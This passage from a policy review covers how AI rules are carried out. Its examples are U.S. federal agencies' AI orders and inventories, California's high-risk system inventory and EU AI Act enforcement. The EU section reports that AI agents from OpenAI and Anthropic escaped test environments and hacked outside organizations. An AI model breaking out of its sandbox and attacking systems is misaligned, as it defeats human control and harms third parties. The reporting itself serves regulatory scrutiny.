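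Pahlka concedes much of this. She told ChinaTalk that "there are constituencies for every dumb thing," and that legislators' disagreement over goals will be a significant obstacle to the freedom she wants for agencies. She also distinguishes accidental dysfunction from rules that she thinks legislators designed to make a program work badly. Her example is work requirements for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. She thinks voters will have to reject rules like these. When her interviewer guessed that about 80% of the problem could be fixed before real ideological disputes arose, she said he might be right but gave no figure of her own.

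Pahlka and the reviewer still disagree about how policy and implementation are related. The reviewer treats implementation as the step that follows winning a law, while Pahlka thinks it also affects which laws get made. She argues that implementation is now so slow that voters are reacting to decisions from two administrations ago, and that if government moved faster, politicians would face the consequences of a bad law at the next election. For that to work, voters would have to notice the law's effect and blame the right people, which is difficult when a program passes through Congress, a federal department and fifty states.

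### Policy that depends on the president

The difficulty of passing laws helps to explain why so much American AI policy has come from the White House. An executive order doesn't need sixty votes in the Senate, but a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 in the first week of his second term, in January 2025.

*AI policy must fail gracefully*, a 2026 essay in Asterisk, treats that revocation as a design failure. The title refers to the engineering idea that a good system keeps working, perhaps less well, when one part fails, as an airplane can land after losing an engine. The essay argues that AI policy lacks this protection because its designers assumed that the executive branch would always supply the expertise and oversight.

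What happened to M-24-10 partly supports this. Some of its requirements survived because they were also required by statute. Congress had required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and agencies to publish inventories and compliance plans, so the Trump administration had to replace the memorandum rather than drop it. No statute required the opt-outs, and they mostly disappeared. But the administration kept the Chief AI Officers, whom Biden's order had introduced, because it wanted them for its own purposes. So a policy can outlast a president without a law, and even where a law exists, a new president can change much of what agencies do under it.

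The Asterisk essay's first proposal, protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, goes beyond Pahlka's subject because it doesn't concern government's own use of AI. An engineer who sees a new model behave dangerously in testing may have no protected way to report it, because most whistleblower laws cover only violations of law and few laws yet govern AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would protect workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a security flaw or a serious danger to the public. A worker who faced retaliation could go to federal court if the Department of Labor had not issued a final decision within 180 days. The essay acknowledges that a hostile department could rush out a bad decision before the deadline, but the department would then have to defend it publicly.

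The essay also calls for technical experts who do not answer to the president. Congress created such a staff, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. It could revive that office or build something similar. A more ambitious plan would have the Federal Trade Commission run a network of experts to help state attorneys general, who enforce many of the laws that apply to AI products but mostly lack technical staff. According to the essay, this would probably require a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress. The president also appoints the commission's members, so the network's independence would depend heavily on how Congress wrote the law.

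Pahlka might object that spreading authority creates more people who can say no. The essay accepts that this could slow a future administration with good policies. But an agency could still act without prior approval from either a court that hears a complaint after 180 days or an adviser to Congress. Expert staff for Congress would also serve Pahlka's aim of getting technical knowledge to the people who write laws. She likes that fifty states can try different approaches, and told ChinaTalk that civil service reform must not bring mass turnover and a culture of fear with every new president.

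Pahlka and the Asterisk essay differ on which failure to prepare for. Pahlka mostly describes officials who want a program to work but cannot make it happen. The Asterisk essay focuses on an administration that could carry out the policy but does not want to, or that uses its power against critics. Giving agencies more freedom helps in the first case but can do harm in the second. The essay also criticizes the Trump administration for tying federal infrastructure money to states' AI rules. The Institute for Progress review recommends the same kind of funding condition to get power lines built.

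A government could prepare for both failures. It could speed up agencies' adoption of AI by simplifying purchases and separating low-risk uses from dangerous ones, while states and independent auditors learn to evaluate AI systems themselves. Their expertise would be useful even under a friendly president if federal agencies fell too far behind the companies they deal with. Outsiders would be less useful for supplying replacement tools in an emergency, because even a tool built in advance would have to go through federal approvals, purchasing and staff training before an agency could use it.

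## How AI orders and laws have been carried out

Pahlka expected agencies to apply AI rules too strictly. But when researchers first checked what agencies had done about federal AI orders, they mostly found inaction.

Lawrence and colleagues broke the 2019 order, the 2020 order and the AI in Government Act into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that these had been carried out, and could confirm fewer than 40%. About 88% of the agencies that probably owed an AI plan under the 2019 order had not published one. Roughly half of the agencies they checked had no public inventory of AI uses, including some that were clearly using machine learning. Agencies may have done some of the other work without publishing it, but failing to publish an inventory was itself a failure because the inventories were meant for the public.

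Pahlka's prediction could still be right, because it was about safeguards that an agency must complete before it can use a tool. Officials at an agency that skips its reports may be too nervous to launch a chatbot. Lawrence and colleagues also couldn't count tools that agencies considered and then dropped.

### Whether the rules held back AI

The inventories are rough evidence that the safeguards OMB issued in 2024 did not scare agencies away from AI. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared 11 agencies and found that their reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282. GAO looked at the same agencies in both years, so the rise did not come from adding agencies to the count. Some agencies may have listed their existing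 tools more thoroughly, but that is less likely to explain the rise in generative AI, which was still new.

Agencies did not have to meet M-24-10's safeguards until December 2024, so the 2025 figures are a better test. Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, from 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The 2025 total leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, and agencies had already retired about 9% of the uses on the list, according to FedScoop.

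The rules did not stop AI adoption from growing, but it might have grown faster without them. By 2025 a new administration was pushing agencies to use AI, and the models had improved. The inventories also count a tool that summarizes meetings the same as one that flags suspicious benefit claims. Office chatbots could be driving up the total while agencies hold back in benefits work, where Pahlka expected caution to do the most harm. Brookings adds that some offices are unsure what to report, and that the inventories miss any AI agencies used through DOGE.

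### What pressure from the White House achieved

Agencies did much better with Biden's 2023 AI order. GAO checked 13 of the order's requirements and rated them all "fully implemented" (*Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements*, 2024).

The order contained more than 100 requirements, though, and GAO chose ones that had clear deliverables, affected the whole government and were due by the end of March 2024. Most of the work fell to a few central offices, such as OMB and the federal personnel office. Some requirements were easy to meet, such as one to convene a council and another to "consider" a hiring authority. GAO also counted requirements as fully met when the work was late. For example, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, finalized a framework in June that had been due in January.

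The result fits Lawrence and colleagues' argument that agencies carry out orders that specify who must do what. It can't prove the argument, because GAO left out the vague requirements, so they can't be compared with the specific ones.

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), a Stanford team that again included Daniel Ho, ran a broader test in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. They searched public records on 266 agencies up to October 2024, interviewed some Chief AI Officers and read agencies' budget requests. They found that 30 of the 35 large agencies (86%) had published either a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a statement that they didn't use AI covered by it. By contrast, few agencies had published the plans that the 2019 order required. The two groups of agencies are not the same, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain much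 of it.

Pressure from the White House probably helped. M-24-10 set a deadline for every agency to produce the same kind of document, and White House officials were paying attention. The effect was much weaker among small agencies. Of all 266 agencies, only 55 had published a plan or statement and 80 had publicly named a Chief AI Officer.

It is harder to tell whether the paperwork made agencies more capable, but the early signs were poor. Of the 80 named officers, 89% already had another major job, most often as chief information officer. Only one agency had hired its officer from outside government. In their budget requests for 2025, 65% of agencies asked for no money specifically for AI. The Defense Department asked for $435 million, and the other agencies that made requests asked for an average of $270,000 for the officer's staff and operations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty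 about the budget may have held requests down. Agencies would also have drafted much of these requests before OMB finished M-24-10.

Few of the plans were as specific as they should have been about safeguards for generative AI. Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 25 said they were writing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards, and 9 explained how the safeguards worked. Two-thirds of the plans listed obstacles to using AI responsibly, most commonly a shortage of money, skilled staff or technical infrastructure. This is close to what Pahlka predicted, since these agencies produced the document but reported in it that they lacked the means to do the work. Still, a written list of obstacles gives OMB and Congress something to act on, which the lack of reporting in 2022 did not.

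GAO later found a case in which agencies needed a more specific rule. OMB had said that agencies should share what they learned from buying AI through a common online repository. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. Officials at all four agencies said they weren't ready to share lessons because their agencies' policies didn't require them to collect any. Unlike the GPS case, where a suggestion became a requirement as it was passed down, OMB's instruction didn't reach the people doing the buying. GAO recommended that each agency add the requirement to its policy, and all four agreed. More staff might have helped too, but officials could have recorded which contract terms had worked without new hires.

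Some safeguards depend on having enough people. In October 2026, a technology official at the Agriculture Department called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Without people to do the reviews, an agency can't carry out even a good policy on human review.

### The April 2026 deadline

Most of these requirements had no penalty. M-25-21 was stricter because it told agencies to apply its safeguards to high-impact AI by April 3, 2026 or stop using that AI. Soon after that deadline, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their published inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

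| Agency | What it had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development | Nothing apparent |
| Labor | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any tool that fell short | Nothing apparent |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring procedures and an independent review |
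| State | Retired one high-impact use and kept two | Information on how people could appeal |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one remaining high-impact tool in use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact tools in use, including Microsoft 365 Copilot | No safeguards required after the change |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update and did not reply | Unknown |

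The deadline had an effect, since some agencies withdrew tools and Veterans Affairs documented 90 of them. But agencies largely had to enforce the rule on themselves. They were supposed to comply or stop using a tool, yet the Environmental Protection Agency still listed a high-impact tool as deployed although it had not met every requirement. A completed inventory field also shows only that an agency says it tested a tool, not whether the test was good.

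Reclassification is the hardest response to interpret. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a general office assistant, and it is hard to see why the Energy Department treated it as high-impact. Perhaps an official applied the label to be safe, as Pahlka would expect, and the department later corrected the mistake. But changing the label was also the easiest way to meet the deadline, and the inventory doesn't show why the department did it.

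The best small example of applying the rules too broadly comes from the same department. Los Alamos National Laboratory uses an AI tool to find lessons in old documents. The department classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant it needed neither safeguards nor a waiver, but the department filled in the safeguards anyway and had its Chief AI Officer waive the independent review. The entry may be left over from an earlier classification, but it looks like the confusion that Pahlka described.

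FedScoop found almost no other waivers. That fits Stanford RegLab's warning that officials would be afraid to grant them, but agencies also have little reason to ask for a waiver when they can reclassify a tool instead.

Homeland Security's silence casts doubt on judging agencies by their plans, because in Langevin's comparison it was the department with the well-developed procedure for waivers and risk assessments. It also uses some of the most contested AI in government, including Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year.

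Agencies can also read the high-impact category too narrowly from the start. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and in September 2026 its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A month earlier, the federal personnel office had said that AI tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside the category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes. The personnel office wanted agencies to use more AI and chose the looser reading, so rules do not always become stricter as they pass from OMB to the offices below it.

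### California's inventory

California shows how much can depend on whether anyone checks an agency's answer. Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023, requires the state's technology department to list every "high-risk" automated decision system in state government each year. A system is high-risk if it makes or helps make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice.

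The California Department of Technology wrote to 204 agencies to compile its first list of high-risk automated decision systems. It reported in *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) that 198 had replied and that none used such a system. This was wrong. The corrections department had used software called COMPAS to score prisoners for at least a decade. The unemployment agency, which Pahlka had tried to help in 2020, had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people over the Christmas holidays that year, as KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) recounts.

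Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, blames a lack of technical talent and an improvised process of two emails. The department says it sent weekly reminders and another after the deadline. But the reminders were meant to get agencies to reply, not to check their answers. In CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), the researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson describe requesting the underlying data and receiving a single spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency.

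The California Department of Technology's second list, published in June 2026, included more systems than the first. The department surveyed 182 agencies and then interviewed those that reported a high-risk system. The resulting *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use, including COMPAS, the unemployment agency's fraud detector and a tool that California State University uses to detect AI-written assignments. The law's definition had not changed. The department told legislators that it found more systems because it had examined the agencies' answers more thoroughly, which supports Pahlka's view that the work after a law passes can decide what the law achieves.

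The new process could still miss systems that agencies left out. The department interviewed the agencies that reported systems and took the others at their word, so mistaken reports were easier to catch than omissions. Six agencies withdrew systems they had first reported. Each agency decides for itself whether its system meets the definition. Copeland and Glaberson name systems that were left out, including one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and they point out that an agency faces no penalty for misjudging whether its system qualifies.

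They also reject the inventory approach. In their view, requiring an inventory means accepting that agencies will use these systems and building a bureaucracy around them, so even a perfect list would not protect anyone from a bad decision. Better implementation cannot resolve this disagreement about policy.

### Enforcing the EU AI Act

The cases above concern governments managing their own AI. Regulating AI companies is different because they can dispute what the law covers and challenge decisions in court. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest test of this so far. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models, order them to fix problems, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

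The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, OpenAI had already disclosed that its AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. In October, the Office asked both companies about the hacks.

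On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. As of December 6 it had not opened them. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months is not long for a new regulator's first big case, so the delay alone is poor evidence of weakness.

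The Commission's main difficulty may be legal. The AI Act exempts research and generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when these agents escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the hacks at all. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If a court rejected that theory, the Commission would lose no matter how many engineers it had hired, and only legislators could change the law to cover such cases.

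The EU's AI Office is also short of staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff if the 2027 budget allows. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Even if all the new staff joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people combined.

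But the number of staff matters less than their skills. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and such backgrounds suit a hacking case. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that the office should focus its few enforcers on the small number of companies with the most capable models. A regulator that oversees only those companies may need far fewer people than one that must inspect every employer using AI to screen job applicants.

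That broader work falls largely to national authorities, and less is known about their capacity to do it. Each member state had to name its authorities and a single contact point by August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an undated note from the law firm CMS, says that every country has since complied. But a country can comply by sending a letter that names an existing regulator, and neither count shows how many people work on AI. The Act requires these authorities to have adequate money, staff and technical resources, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, but it doesn't fund them.

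National authorities also have more time than they expected, because EU lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Most now apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028. Capacity was part of the reason, since the Commission's original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and testing bodies were ready. Politics also mattered. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, and that Commission leaders had not decided whether to regulate more firmly if other countries did not follow.

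The EU also faces pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price." The AI Office would face the same threat when deciding whether to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it had twice the staff.
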